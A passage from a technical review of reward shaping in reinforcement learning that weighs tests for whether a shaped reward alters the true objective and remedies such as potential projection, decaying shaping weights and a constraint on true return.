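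Both approaches are hard to apply to large tasks. The dynamics are usually unknown, so an estimated remainder will rarely be exactly zero, even for a true potential. And if a reward depends on the agent's whole history, the state must include that history.

### Training to convergence and removing the shaping

The most direct test is to train on the shaped reward until performance stops changing, then measure the true return. In a small task, value iteration can solve for the optimal policy exactly under both the original and shaped rewards. In a large task, a learner may stop improving far from the shaped optimum, so a high true return could mean only that the learner has not found a way to exploit the shaped reward.

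A more sensitive version of the test starts from a policy that already does well on the true reward. If further training on the shaped reward raises the shaped return while the true return falls, the two rewards disagree about how to improve a good policy. Using learners with different algorithms and fresh starting weights widens the search for exploits, but these tests can't rule out one that every learner missed.

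Another test is to remove the shaping late in training and continue with the true reward alone. If the true return then rises, the shaping may have been keeping the policy from improving. But a policy that has almost stopped exploring may not change even if it is poor, and a sudden drop in return may mean only that the learner still needed the shaping, which is one reading of the earlier ReLara ablation.

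Even removing a genuine potential leaves the critic's estimates temporarily wrong, as described earlier. A programmer can correct those estimates if the potential is known, but not if the shaping reward is an arbitrary learned one. Removing a known potential of similar size in a parallel run would show how much disturbance to expect.

Bahrpeyma also recommends runs in which the shaper stops adapting but its last reward stays in place. These runs separate the benefit of the reward from the benefit of adapting it, but they don't show whether the reward has changed the objective.

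### Projection, decay and constraints

Keeping only the potential part from the canonicalization above restores the guarantee if terminal potentials are zero. In the two-state example, this gives B a potential of 0.5, the same result as moving the weight inside the potential.

Projection may remove the useful part of the shaping reward. In a one-step task, for example, it deletes any direct preference between two actions. Some evidence of this loss comes from Behboudian and colleagues, who corrected the method that converts arbitrary advice into a potential. According to Bahrpeyma, the corrected method lost much of its benefit in their tests.

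Decaying weights let a shaping reward guide early training and then fade. In the example with offers, the better learner's best choice is correct again once the weight on the 0.8 bonus falls below about 0.85. But below 0.625, the short-sighted learner goes back to taking 1 every time. Decay therefore suits shaping that speeds up learning, but it undoes shaping that compensates for a permanent limitation. Projection would also undo that compensation, since a potential cannot change what the short-sighted learner ends up preferring.

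Decay also works only if the learner is still exploring when the weight becomes small. PIES, the fading method that Behboudian and colleagues proposed instead of converting advice into a potential, reduces part of this problem. It uses the advice directly when choosing actions and does not change the reward, so the agent's estimates of the true reward need no correction when the advice ends.

A constraint on true return would keep the shaping but limit the damage:

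maximize the shaped return, subject to J(π) ≥ J(base policy) − ε,

where ε is the loss that the designer will tolerate. With the better learner's unshaped policy as the base and a small ε, this would forbid waiting for bad offers. It would allow an intended change that raises the true return. The learned shapers described so far do not impose this constraint, so its value for them is untested.

A constraint that the true return not fall below the unshaped learner's return would be weakest in the tasks that most need shaping. If the unshaped learner never finds a reward, its return is zero, and almost any policy meets the constraint when the true reward is never negative. If the unshaped learner's return is high, a tight constraint could rule out the temporary losses that exploration requires. The designer would also need enough episodes to distinguish a real fall in true return from noise.
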